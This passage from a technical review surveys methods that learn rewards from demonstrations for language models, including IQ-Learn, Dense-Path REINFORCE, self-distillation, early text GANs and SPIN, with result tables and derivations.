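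On T5, IQ-Learn slightly outperformed SFT in quality, most clearly in maths accuracy, and had a larger lead in diversity. Adding a plain entropy bonus to SFT did not have the same effect. Accuracy fell steeply as the bonus grew, and on XSUM a weight of 0.1 ruined the large model's summaries. This fits the tenant example, because a plain bonus favours all tokens equally, including those no demonstrator would write.

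On PaLM 2, IQ-Learn did best on all three tasks tested, mainly when sampling at low temperature, though SFT covered part of the trade-off between quality and diversity at lower accuracy. On WMT22, SFT scored 32.34 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, while IQ-Learn scored between 33.69 and 35.68 for $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1. IQ-Learn achieved most of the gain at 0.05 (34.84), so it did not need careful tuning on this task.

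The team also trained the smallest T5 on subsets of GSM8K and XSUM of different sizes, and IQ-Learn kept its lead at every size. On the smallest XSUM subsets, SFT's scores declined as it overfitted, but IQ-Learn's did not. An entropy bonus did not give the same protection. Since IQ-Learn's loss permits memorisation, its protection against overfitting must come from how a real network learns under that loss.

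**Cost.** IQ-Learn in this form needs no text from the model being trained. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's discriminator method, has to generate answers for every update. The table gives times in milliseconds:

| Step | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
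| Generating a batch of answers | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

On T5-XL, an IQ-Learn update takes about 31% longer than an SFT update, while GAIL takes about three times as long as SFT when generation time is included.

GAIL was also unstable. On T5 it worked only when training started from an SFT checkpoint, and on PaLM 2 the researchers found it very difficult to stabilise. One cause is that a language model controls when its answer ends. If the discriminator gives negative rewards, the model learns to stop immediately, and if the rewards are all positive, it learns to keep writing. On XSUM, the summaries often ran to the maximum length while their quality dropped. Adding the SFT loss to the GAIL loss fixed much of this.

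In an online variant, the researchers applied the squared penalty to text the model had generated as well as to demonstrations. On GSM8K, this made outputs considerably more varied but barely raised accuracy. They explain the small gain with a toy maze in which actions sometimes go wrong. When the agent could return to its path after an error, online training beat offline training by more than 11% in success rate. When it could not, the difference was much smaller. Ordinary text generation resembles the case where the agent cannot return, since a model cannot delete a token it has written.

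To test whether the reward tracks quality, the team summed the token rewards of each generated answer and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the task's own metric. They used the online variant of IQ-Learn, with 10% generated text. On TL;DR, the correlation with ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, was 0.64 for IQ-Learn and −0.05 for rewards read from an SFT model. On WMT22, the correlation with BLEU was 0.43 for IQ-Learn and −0.05 for SFT. On GSM8K, where the metric is whether the final number is right, the correlation was only 0.17 for IQ-Learn and between −0.02 and 0.04 for SFT.

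The SFT figures weaken Wang and colleagues' assumption that the offsets in SFT logits are small enough to ignore. The IQ-Learn figures are better, but ROUGE and BLEU measure resemblance to a reference text, so these figures mostly show that the reward is higher for answers written like the demonstrations. Of the three tasks, only GSM8K has a metric that checks correctness, and there the correlation is weak. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because the metric scores only the final number. In the 2021 paper *IQ-Learn*, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on a simulated hopping robot. Robot tasks have a known reward that depends on each movement, but nobody has such a reward for text.

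### Rewards that differ only by a potential

Li and colleagues avoid the unknown values by using a 1999 theorem on reward shaping by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. The theorem covers any function $F$ that assigns a number to each piece of text. The reward for each token is increased by $F(s') - F(s)$, the change in $F$ when the token is added. Over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $F$ of the finished answer minus $F$ of the prompt. If $F$ is zero for every finished answer, the total reward for every answer to a prompt shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Researchers call $F$ a potential, after potential energy in physics, where the change depends only on the start and end points.

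For example, in "The color of the sky is blue", reward A gives 1 for "blue", while reward B gives 1 for "is" and a penalty for any word other than "blue" after it. A becomes B if the text ending in "is" has a potential of 1 and all other texts have a potential of 0.

For an SFT model read as a soft Q-function with $\gamma = 1$,

$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + v(s') - v(s)$$

So a token's log-probability is its implicit reward plus a shaping term, with $v$ as the potential. Li and colleagues can therefore use log-probabilities as rewards without estimating $v$. They train with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that scales each token's gradient by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. Using log-probabilities lowers that sum by $v(s)$, which depends only on the text so far, so subtracting it does not change the average gradient.

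### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers an answer's total. This is GAIL's length problem again, with the sign of the negative-reward case, and it is why Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under the halfway checkpoint:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

A token earns a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely. The team tried checkpoints from across the training run and got the best results with one near the midpoint. They attribute this to early checkpoints making the rewards larger and noisier, and late ones being so close to the final model that little signal remains.

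They scored two answers to a question about Eliza, who earns \$10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and who worked 45 hours. The correct answer adds \$400 and $5 \times 1.2 \times 10 = \$60$ to get \$460. They then edited the answer to multiply by 2.2, which gives \$510. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first "2" of "2.2" received a low reward, the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed, and the wrong total scored lower than the right one. The "5" for the overtime hours, which the model had worked out without writing the subtraction, also received a high reward. This is a single example with a planted error, and a number that clashes with the question is easier to spot than a mistake the model would make itself.

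For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset, then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of its SFT starting point. The table shows win rates in per cent on the AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA test prompts, in that order. SPIN and GSIL are rival methods that also learn from demonstrations and the model's own answers. The whole-answer variant uses the same reward $\hat r$ but gives it all at the end of the answer.

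| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Whole-answer variant | Dense-Path REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 / 53.3 / 53.0 | 58.1 / 56.7 / 61.0 | 57.9 / 60.3 / 60.8 | 60.6 / 62.5 / 62.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.5 / 51.4 / 57.5 | 56.2 / 53.3 / 56.2 | 55.9 / 54.6 / 54.0 | 57.3 / 55.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3 / 55.0 / 53.0 | 59.2 / 54.8 / 54.0 | 46.6 / 49.8 / 47.3 | 61.0 / 60.7 / 59.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 / 54.7 / 58.7 | 60.3 / 57.1 / 60.8 | 65.6 / 58.0 / 64.5 | 66.7 / 58.9 / 66.8 |

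Dense-Path REINFORCE beat SFT in all twelve comparisons, and its margin over the better of SPIN and GSIL ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 points. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, it gained between 0.22 and 0.46 points over SFT, though GSIL did slightly better on Gemma. The win rates have no error bars. LIMA has 300 test prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of almost 3 points, and the smaller gaps between methods could be noise. GPT-4o's preference for Dense-Path REINFORCE over SFT is consistent enough to be real, but LLM judges often favour longer answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

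### Why the gains do not follow from the theory

The implicit reward $r$ is defined so that the SFT model is already the best policy when the objective includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. The same holds when log-probabilities are used as the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that maximising a teacher's log-probability plus entropy is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to the teacher, so a model that starts as a copy of its teacher is already at the minimum. Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward can therefore change an SFT model only if its objective differs from the one that defined the reward.

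*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the best policy when training instead maximises a model's own log-probability, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from that model. This policy raises each answer's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. At $\beta = 1$ the tenant replies go from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.11, 0.24 and 0.66. Training has sharpened the model's distribution without adding any information about which reply is better. Whether real quality rises depends on the covariance between quality and log-probability. Sharpening helps if the model's most probable answers tend to be its best ones, and hurts if they tend to be common mistakes.

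Li and colleagues tested this case directly in an ablation that drops the halfway checkpoint and trains on $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone. The resulting models won between 40.3% and 50.6% of comparisons with SFT, so log-probability was a poor guide to quality on these chat prompts, and the full method's success depends on the checkpoint.

But the shaping theorem does not cover subtracting the checkpoint's log-probabilities. Under the theorem, $r$ and $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ rank whole answers identically, so if log-probabilities favour short answers, $r$ does too. Subtracting $\log \pi_{\text{half}}$ corrects this bias by changing the ranking, so $\hat r$ is no longer a shaped version of $r$. Li and colleagues bound how much the checkpoint shifts the returns, but their derivation assumes that the final model and the checkpoint have the same implicit reward. If they did, their probabilities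 would be identical and $\hat r$ would be zero everywhere.

The method is better described as extrapolation, because training keeps moving in the direction that SFT was taking and goes past the demonstrators. Suppose that the halfway checkpoint gives the tenant replies probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, midway between the base model and the demonstrators. If a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ holds the policy near the SFT model, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{half}})^{1/\beta}$. This policy writes the detailed note 63% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, though demonstrators write it only 50% of the time. The paper's KL weight is 0.00001, so in practice the length of the run must limit the overshoot. The gains in win rate suggest that the direction was good on these prompts.

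Another experiment gives limited evidence against plain sharpening. The method kept its advantage on LIMA when the team varied the sampling temperature of both models, and lowering the temperature is the usual low-compute way to sharpen a model. However, Tomihari and Sato prove that temperature, which acts on one token at a time, generally cannot reproduce the sharpening of whole answers.

Li and colleagues also offer a guarantee that progress on $\hat r$ carries over to $r$. If the policy's total under $\hat r$ rises by $m$, its total under $r$ rises by at least

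$$m - 2H\,\max_{s,a}|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)|$$

where $H$ is the length of the answer in tokens. The loss term grows in proportion to length. At the paper's limit of 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token uses up more than 20 units of $m$. The maximum also runs over every token in every possible text, including those the policy would never write, where log-probabilities are least reliable. The factor of $2H$ is a worst case that applies when the old and new policies never produce the same text, so actual losses could be much smaller, but for long answers the guarantee says almost nothing. Nor can the paper's other bound, on the error of the reward itself, fill the gap, since it does not hold for rewards read from an ordinary SFT model.

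### Do the token-level rewards find the right tokens?

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes two other methods, both from work on reasoning, that use the same kind of reward. PRIME compares the log-probabilities of a trained reward model with those of a reference model. SPRO uses the policy itself, so it needs no reward model.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward of this form on maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They isolated what token-level credit adds to the credit for the whole answer, and measured how well that addition's effect on the model's weights aligns with a direction that raises accuracy, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. A compute-intensive reward that samples several continuations from points within each answer scored 0.84. The log-probability difference scored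 −0.01, the same as the sampling-based reward when they shuffled it at random within each answer.

That result does not apply exactly to Dense-Path REINFORCE, which compares two SFT checkpoints and was tested by Li and colleagues on chat prompts. Their results are mixed. On Llama, Qwen and Gemma, giving the reward token by token beat giving it all at the end by only 0.6 to 5.8 points, so most of the gain on those models came from the whole-answer total. On Mistral, the whole-answer variant did worse than SFT, while the token-level variant did clearly better. A high alignment score also does not guarantee better training. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, adding the expensive reward with a large weight cut accuracy by 12.4 points compared with rewarding final answers alone.

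### A demonstration in the prompt

A newer method replaces the halfway checkpoint with the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use as the reward for a token

$$r_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) - \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $c$ is a demonstration for prompt $x$. The student model writes an answer without seeing $c$, and each token earns more if seeing $c$ would have made it more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this as IRL. In place of the unknown best policy in the implicit reward formula, they put the model with the demonstration in view. To prevent copying, the prompt asks for a response of the model's own.

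They checked the substitution with Qwen 2.5 7B on a task that requires the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. Because the demonstration contains the correct call, the perfect score is weak evidence by itself, so they also read 50 of the reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The model with the demonstration in its prompt also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

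The IRL interpretation is less exact than the algebra suggests. With a KL penalty in the objective, rescaling the reward changes the best policy, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The derivation nevertheless discards the factor $\beta$, on the assumption that rescaling a reward never changes the best policy. The equivalence holds for the reverse KL divergence, but the forward divergence worked best in practice, so the recommended algorithm does not maximise the derived reward.

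Drawing demonstrations from a pool of correct answers reduces the variety of a model's outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy when training averages over these demonstrations. Under that policy, each answer's probability grows according to how much, on average, seeing another correct answer raises its likelihood. The reward therefore favours correct answers that resemble the others. Suppose two correct proofs start out equally likely, and one uses the same method as most correct proofs. If seeing another proof adds 1 to the log-probability of the standard proof and nothing to that of the unusual one, then with a KL penalty of weight 1 the standard proof ends up about 1.65 times as likely as the unusual one.

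## Why early adversarial text generators lost to maximum likelihood

Training a discriminator is the older way to get a reward from demonstrations, and in its first years it worked poorly on text. The idea came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had made rapid progress on images since 2014. A GAN pairs a discriminator with a generator, which plays the role of a policy. By 2019 researchers had built at least a dozen versions for text. They hoped a generator that practised on its own text would avoid the compounding errors of a model that only copies.

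In 2018 several teams carefully tested early adversarial text generators and found that ordinary maximum likelihood, the objective behind supervised fine-tuning (SFT), did as well or better. Unlike today's chatbots, the adversarial systems were mostly small recurrent networks that wrote single sentences without a prompt. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes them as having "famously suffered from mode collapse and training instability".

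### Training through a sampled word

An image GAN trains its generator by differentiation. The discriminator's output depends smoothly on every pixel, so its gradient gives the small change to each pixel that would make the image look more real, and the chain rule carries that correction back to the generator's weights. With text, the correction can't get past the step where the generator picks a word, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can be moved from 0.50 to 0.51.

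Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, avoided the problem by treating the generator as a reinforcement learning policy. The reward for a finished sentence is the discriminator's output $D$. A policy gradient needs only the value of that reward and never its derivative:

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t Q_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$Q_t$ is the final reward the generator can expect after choosing token $y_t$. The discriminator scores only complete sentences, so Yu and colleagues estimated $Q_t$ by letting the current generator finish the sentence several times and averaging the scores. Suppose the generator has written "A man is riding a" and adds "horse". If three completions score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the estimate of $Q_t$ for "horse" is 0.6. If it had added "the" instead and the completions had averaged 0.1, the estimate would have been 0.1.

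Yu and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood, then trained the discriminator on its output, and finally trained the two against each other. When they cut the maximum-likelihood stage to 20 epochs, far short of convergence, adversarial training improved the generator slowly and erratically. They explain that a nearly random generator produces gibberish, which the discriminator classifies as fake with high confidence, so almost every word receives the same low reward.

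SeqGAN's main test used an artificial language. A randomly initialised network, the oracle, generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data, and the researchers could then compute the exact probability the oracle assigned to each sequence the trained models produced. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 9.04 for maximum likelihood and 8.74 for SeqGAN. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry tried to pick out the human-written poems from a mixture of 60. They judged SeqGAN's poems to be human 54% of the time, compared with 42% for maximum likelihood and 60% for real poems.

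### Judging a model at more than one temperature

A generator that wrote one excellent poem and repeated it forever would do well on both of these tests. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) made this their central objection in *Language GANs Falling Short*, and pointed out that any language model can trade diversity for quality without further training if its sampling temperature $\alpha$ is lowered. The temperature divides the model's logits before they become probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescaling. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely words, and at 0 the model always picks the top one.

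Suppose that only "mat", "sofa" and the nonsensical "Tuesday" can follow "The cat sat on the". A maximum-likelihood model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an adversarially trained model gives them 0.80, 0.09 and 0.11.

| Model | Temperature | Share of nonsense | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 20% | 62% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 11% | 34% |
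| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 | 11% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 18% | 50% |

At temperature 1, the adversarial model looks better than the maximum-likelihood model on quality but worse on diversity, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better. When the maximum-likelihood model's temperature is lowered to 0.5, it matches the adversarial model's quality with more variety. The adversarial model can match that variety at temperature 1.5, but it produces more nonsense. A temperature sweep repeats this comparison over a range of temperatures and plots quality against diversity for each model.

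Caccia and colleagues' maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 on the artificial language at temperature 1, worse than SeqGAN (lower is better). Shi, Chen and colleagues had reached the best adversarial score, 6.91, with a method closer to IRL in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The maximum-likelihood model scored 5.50 at temperature 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, where it writes practically the same sequence every time. Shi and colleagues measured a score of 5.75 for the oracle's own sequences. A model can beat the real data on this test by repeating itself, so the test is not a valid measure of how well a model has learned the language.

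Maximum likelihood also did better in the sweep on news sentences. Caccia and colleagues measured quality by BLEU against real sentences, and lack of diversity by Self-BLEU. On five-word sequences, LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN that passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator, scored 0.27 on BLEU and 0.51 on Self-BLEU. Maximum likelihood at temperature 0.8 was better on both, at 0.32 and 0.41. SeqGAN's output was more diverse, with a Self-BLEU of 0.27, but its BLEU was only 0.09. The team also built its own GAN from the best parts of earlier ones and gave it 300 hyperparameter trials, six times as many as maximum likelihood got, but it still did worse than maximum likelihood at every level of diversity.

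Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU is a weak measure of quality. When they matched a model's BLEU to that of real text, the model's sentences were incoherent. But they got the same ranking from a second pair of measures. One scores generated text with a language model trained on real text, and the other scores real text with a language model trained on generated text.

In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) found that no GAN convincingly beat a plain language model. They tried up to 100 settings for each model and retrained with the best settings seven times, because GAN results varied greatly with the random seed. The simplest SeqGAN variant got slightly higher human ratings than the language model, 3.49 out of 5 against 3.37, but the margin was smaller than its variation between runs, and raters who see one sentence at a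 time cannot notice repetition across samples. When they chose settings by a measure that also reflects diversity, the best settings had the lowest learning rates for the adversarial stage, which left the generator close to its maximum likelihood starting point.

*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training made SeqGAN worse at predicting held-out Wikipedia text. Its score rose from 1.85 to 1.99 bits per character, where lower is better, while the best language models of the time scored about 1.2. This test favours maximum likelihood, which optimises the same quantity, and it cannot detect compounding errors because it feeds each model real text at every step. The sweeps can detect them because they evaluate text the models generated. From the sweeps, Caccia and colleagues concluded that compounding errors did less harm than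 the difficulty of adversarial training.

### What made the training fail

One difficulty was noise in the gradient. A policy gradient learns from sampled sentences, and sampling at temperature 1 regularly produces a very unlikely word. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray et al., 2020) cites an estimate that more than 99.96% of 20-word samples contain one. One such word can make a whole sentence look fake, so the sensible words around it get a low reward too. SeqGAN's repeated completions average out some of the noise, but this requires generating many more sentences.

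The discriminator also tended to become accurate too quickly. Earlier work had shown that a classifier could tell machine-written articles and summaries from human ones about 97% of the time. If $D$ is 0.001 for one bad sentence and 0.002 for a slightly better one, sampling noise easily hides the 0.001 gap between their rewards.

Even a good discriminator was reliable only on the kind of text it had trained on. Scialom and colleagues trained one on summaries that a model had sampled at temperature 1. The average probability of being human that it assigned was 0.23 for such summaries and 0.79 for human-written ones. But it assigned 0.76 to summaries the same model wrote by always choosing the most likely word. The reward was therefore least reliable for the model's most probable output, which is what users usually see.

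SeqGAN's objective leads the generator to collapse onto a few outputs. The reward has no term for variety, so against a fixed discriminator the generator maximises it by writing the single highest-scoring sentence every time. The discriminator then learns to reject that sentence, and the generator moves to another. Caccia and colleagues found that the entropy of their GAN's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

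The usual metrics did not reveal this collapse. Semeniuta and colleagues simulated it by removing whole topics from a set of real sentences, and neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the missing topics. BLEU could also fail to penalize nonsense. One GAN that wrote fragments such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into" scored 0.197, close to the language model's 0.204, although human raters gave it 1.4 out of 5 and the language model 3.37.

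### Inferring a reward for each word

Shi and colleagues replaced the discriminator with the maximum-entropy form of IRL, in which a small network assigns a reward to each word. Training this network requires sentences from a policy that is already optimal for its reward. Shi and colleagues instead used the current generator's sentences and weighted each by $e^R/q$, where $R$ is the sentence's total reward and $q$ is the generator's probability of writing it. The generator then maximises total reward plus an entropy bonus.

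They attribute the method's greater diversity to its target distribution, which is proportional to $e^R$ and so never exactly zero. They argue that GANs minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which contains the reverse KL divergence to the data and so penalises text that is absent from the data. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't contain that term, because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. The entropy bonus is a simpler explanation for the diversity, because it rewards the generator for variety and SeqGAN's reward does not.

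On image captions, Shi and colleagues' method did well on a measure that scores real captions against generated ones, which falls when a generator misses some kinds of caption. For four-word sequences it scored 0.660, against 0.549 for LeakGAN and 0.551 for maximum likelihood. People judged its captions to be human-written 55% of the time, compared with 21% for maximum likelihood and 73% for real captions, though each method supplied only 20 sentences. However, Shi and colleagues did not vary the temperature, and on the artificial language a maximum-likelihood model sampled at a lower temperature easily beat their score of 6.91. Their generator also needed maximum-likelihood pretraining.

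### Training without maximum likelihood

Pretraining made it hard to tell what adversarial training could do by itself. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained without it in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*. Their system, ScratchGAN, uses a discriminator that reads a sentence word by word and gives a reward of $2D-1$ after each one, so a sentence that starts well and then gets worse can still earn some reward for its opening. They also regularised the discriminator to stop it memorising the training data. The change that helped most was using larger batches, of at least 512 sentences, which reduced the noise in the gradient.

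"Training Language GANs from Scratch" measured quality with the Fréchet embedding distance, which converts sentences to vectors and compares the mean and spread of the generated vectors with those of real ones. On news sentences, ScratchGAN scored 0.015 and a SeqGAN-like model without pretraining scored 0.084 (lower is better). None of 50 ScratchGAN runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed.

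ScratchGAN slightly outperformed maximum likelihood on this distance, including over a temperature sweep, but did worse when a language model did the scoring. Its perplexity on held-out news was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, and like Tevet and colleagues' test, it favours models trained to predict the next word. Still, the gap is large, and the samples include "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game". The best setting for news discounted rewards by a factor of 0.23 per word, so a reward three words ahead counted for about 1%. In effect, each word was rewarded mainly for fitting the text before it.

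Scialom and colleagues kept the pretraining and changed how the generator explores. The generator samples at low temperature, and a correction in the gradient accounts for the difference between this sampling distribution and the generator's own. The discriminator trains on the same low-temperature samples, so it is accurate on the text used to train the generator. With the 60-million-parameter T5-small, they reported better results than maximum likelihood on unprompted text, question writing and summarisation.

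### Starting from pretrained models

Pretraining on large general collections of text helps both the generator and the discriminator. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the generator and RoBERTa, a pretrained text classifier of similar size, as the discriminator. The discriminator compares a real and a generated answer to the same prompt and predicts which is real. The generator trains with PPO, which limits how much each update can change it. At first, 30% of its training examples are human answers with a fixed high reward, and this share shrinks over time. Training on these examples works much like mixing in the SFT loss, so the method still relies partly on maximum likelihood.

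Human judges compared TextGAIL with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood. When the task was to write a sentence from three given words, they preferred TextGAIL in 60% of comparisons and the GPT-2 model in 35%. For story endings, they preferred TextGAIL in 61% and the GPT-2 model in 23%. TextGAIL showed no significant advantage on captions or news written without a prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest that unprompted text gives people and discriminators less to judge by.

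TextGAIL's ablations show that pretrained weights alone did not make adversarial training stable. Training diverged when SeqGAN's method was applied to the pretrained models, and also when PPO was removed from TextGAIL. Starting the discriminator from random weights cut BLEU on the three-word task from 16.2 to 15.1, below the 15.7 of maximum likelihood, so the gain over maximum likelihood depended on the discriminator's pretraining.

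Wu and colleagues then used the discriminator, without further training, to choose the more sensible of two story endings. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the fine-tuned GPT-2's probabilities and 51%, about chance, for a discriminator without pretraining. The reward captured some common sense that the generator's likelihoods did not.

A large pretrained generator starts close to the demonstrations, so a discriminator can no longer reject all its samples as gibberish, but this only lessens the problem. Wulfmeier and colleagues' adversarial runs on T5 still had to start from an SFT checkpoint. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues start the discriminator from the generator's weights, yet skipping the generator's SFT stage still lowered their scores, which they blame on a discriminator that could separate the two sources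 too easily. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists cycling between outputs and discriminator forgetting as common failures, and counters them by keeping old samples, as Scialom and colleagues did in 2020.

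## Reward models learned from demonstrations without preference labels

TextGAIL's discriminator was still useful after adversarial training ended, which suggests a simpler method. A developer could train a discriminator on demonstrations once, then use it as a reward model for reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection.

Demonstrations contain no rejected answers, unlike the preference pairs used in RLHF. The developer therefore has to find negative examples elsewhere, and the choice of negatives largely determines what the reward measures.

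### What the discriminator learns from its negatives

The best possible discriminator between two sets of answers gives each answer the reward

$$\log \frac{D}{1-D} = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the answer among the positives and the negatives. The reward is high for anything that positives contain more often than negatives, whether or not it makes an answer better.

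Suppose GPT-4 writes demonstrations for the tenant with broken heating. Its replies are polite 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the starting model, and end with "Best wishes" 95% of the time, compared with 5%. If the two habits are independent, politeness adds 0.47 to the reward and curtness subtracts 0.92, while the sign-off adds 2.94 and its absence subtracts 2.94. A curt reply with the sign-off therefore scores 2.03, and a polite reply without it scores −2.47. The discriminator is correct to weight the sign-off more heavily, because it is the better clue to which model wrote the text.

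Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, call this problem heterogeneity. They compare four sources of training data for a reward model:

| Positives | Negatives | Difference in authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Starting model | Large |
| Demonstrations | SFT model | Large, with less difference in quality to learn from |
| SFT model | Starting model | Small, since one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other |
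| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | None, since one model wrote both |

Their method uses the third option, which is the least obvious because it leaves the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data.

### Positives from the fine-tuned model

As in Sun's notes on SFT, the policy is trained to minimise the reverse KL divergence, which means maximising the average of $\log p - \log \pi$ over its own answers. A discriminator trained to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers can estimate this difference as $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is the network's output before it is converted to a probability.

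In principle, the discriminator should be retrained every time the policy changes. Sun and van der Schaar consider this too unstable and resource-intensive for language models, so they train it once. They first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to separate the SFT model's answers from the starting model's, and use it to choose among several answers from the SFT model. The reward is higher for answers that SFT made more likely, so this best-of-N selection moves further in the direction SFT changed the model.

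With these two sets of answers, the best possible discriminator computes $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}} - \log \pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the implicit reward of the SFT model, and anyone with both models' weights can calculate it without further training. A trained discriminator can therefore be a better reward only if it differs from this value, for example by ignoring odd word choices that change an answer's probability but not its quality.

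The choice of positives also solves only part of the authorship problem. SFT would teach the model to write "Best wishes", so the reward would still favour the sign-off, although the sign-off would rarely affect the choice between two answers from a model that nearly always includes it. The choice of positives completely removes only the differences that the smaller model cannot copy, whether these are GPT-4's stylistic quirks or facts that GPT-4 knows and the smaller model doesn't.

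Sun and van der Schaar tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with demonstrations from GPT-4. They used Gemma 2B for helpfulness and the much older GPT-2 for harmlessness. Publicly available reward models, which served as a measure of quality, favoured the chosen combination over both alternatives that used demonstrations as positives. GPT-4 then compared best-of-N selection under the new reward, best-of-N under a reward model trained on human preference pairs, and the plain SFT model. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named in each row:

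| Comparison | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-based reward vs SFT | 67.7 / 14.7 / 17.6 | 93.2 / 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Preference-based reward vs SFT | 48.6 / 26.0 / 25.4 | 94.3 / 3.6 / 2.1 |
| Demonstration-based vs preference-based | 42.2 / 35.1 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 29.8 / 38.3 |

The demonstration-based reward won clearly on harmlessness and lost slightly on helpfulness. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparison, which favours a reward learned from GPT-4's answers over one learned from human choices. The large gains over SFT are more reliable evidence that the reward carries useful information, because both methods in that comparison learned from GPT-4.

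### The model's own answers as the losers

Other methods use the policy as its own discriminator, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced one known as SPIN. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers the prompts in the demonstration set, and training minimises

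$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))}\big)\big], \qquad f(x,y)=\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

where $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ is the model's own answer. The score $f$ is an implicit reward with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for this kind of training, points out that the loss is identical to DPO's, with the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own as the rejected one.

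Chen and colleagues prove that a model which already matches the demonstrators has nothing left to gain from this loss. Whether training gets there depends on $\lambda$. By their own formula, a round carried out perfectly produces

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \left(\frac{p}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

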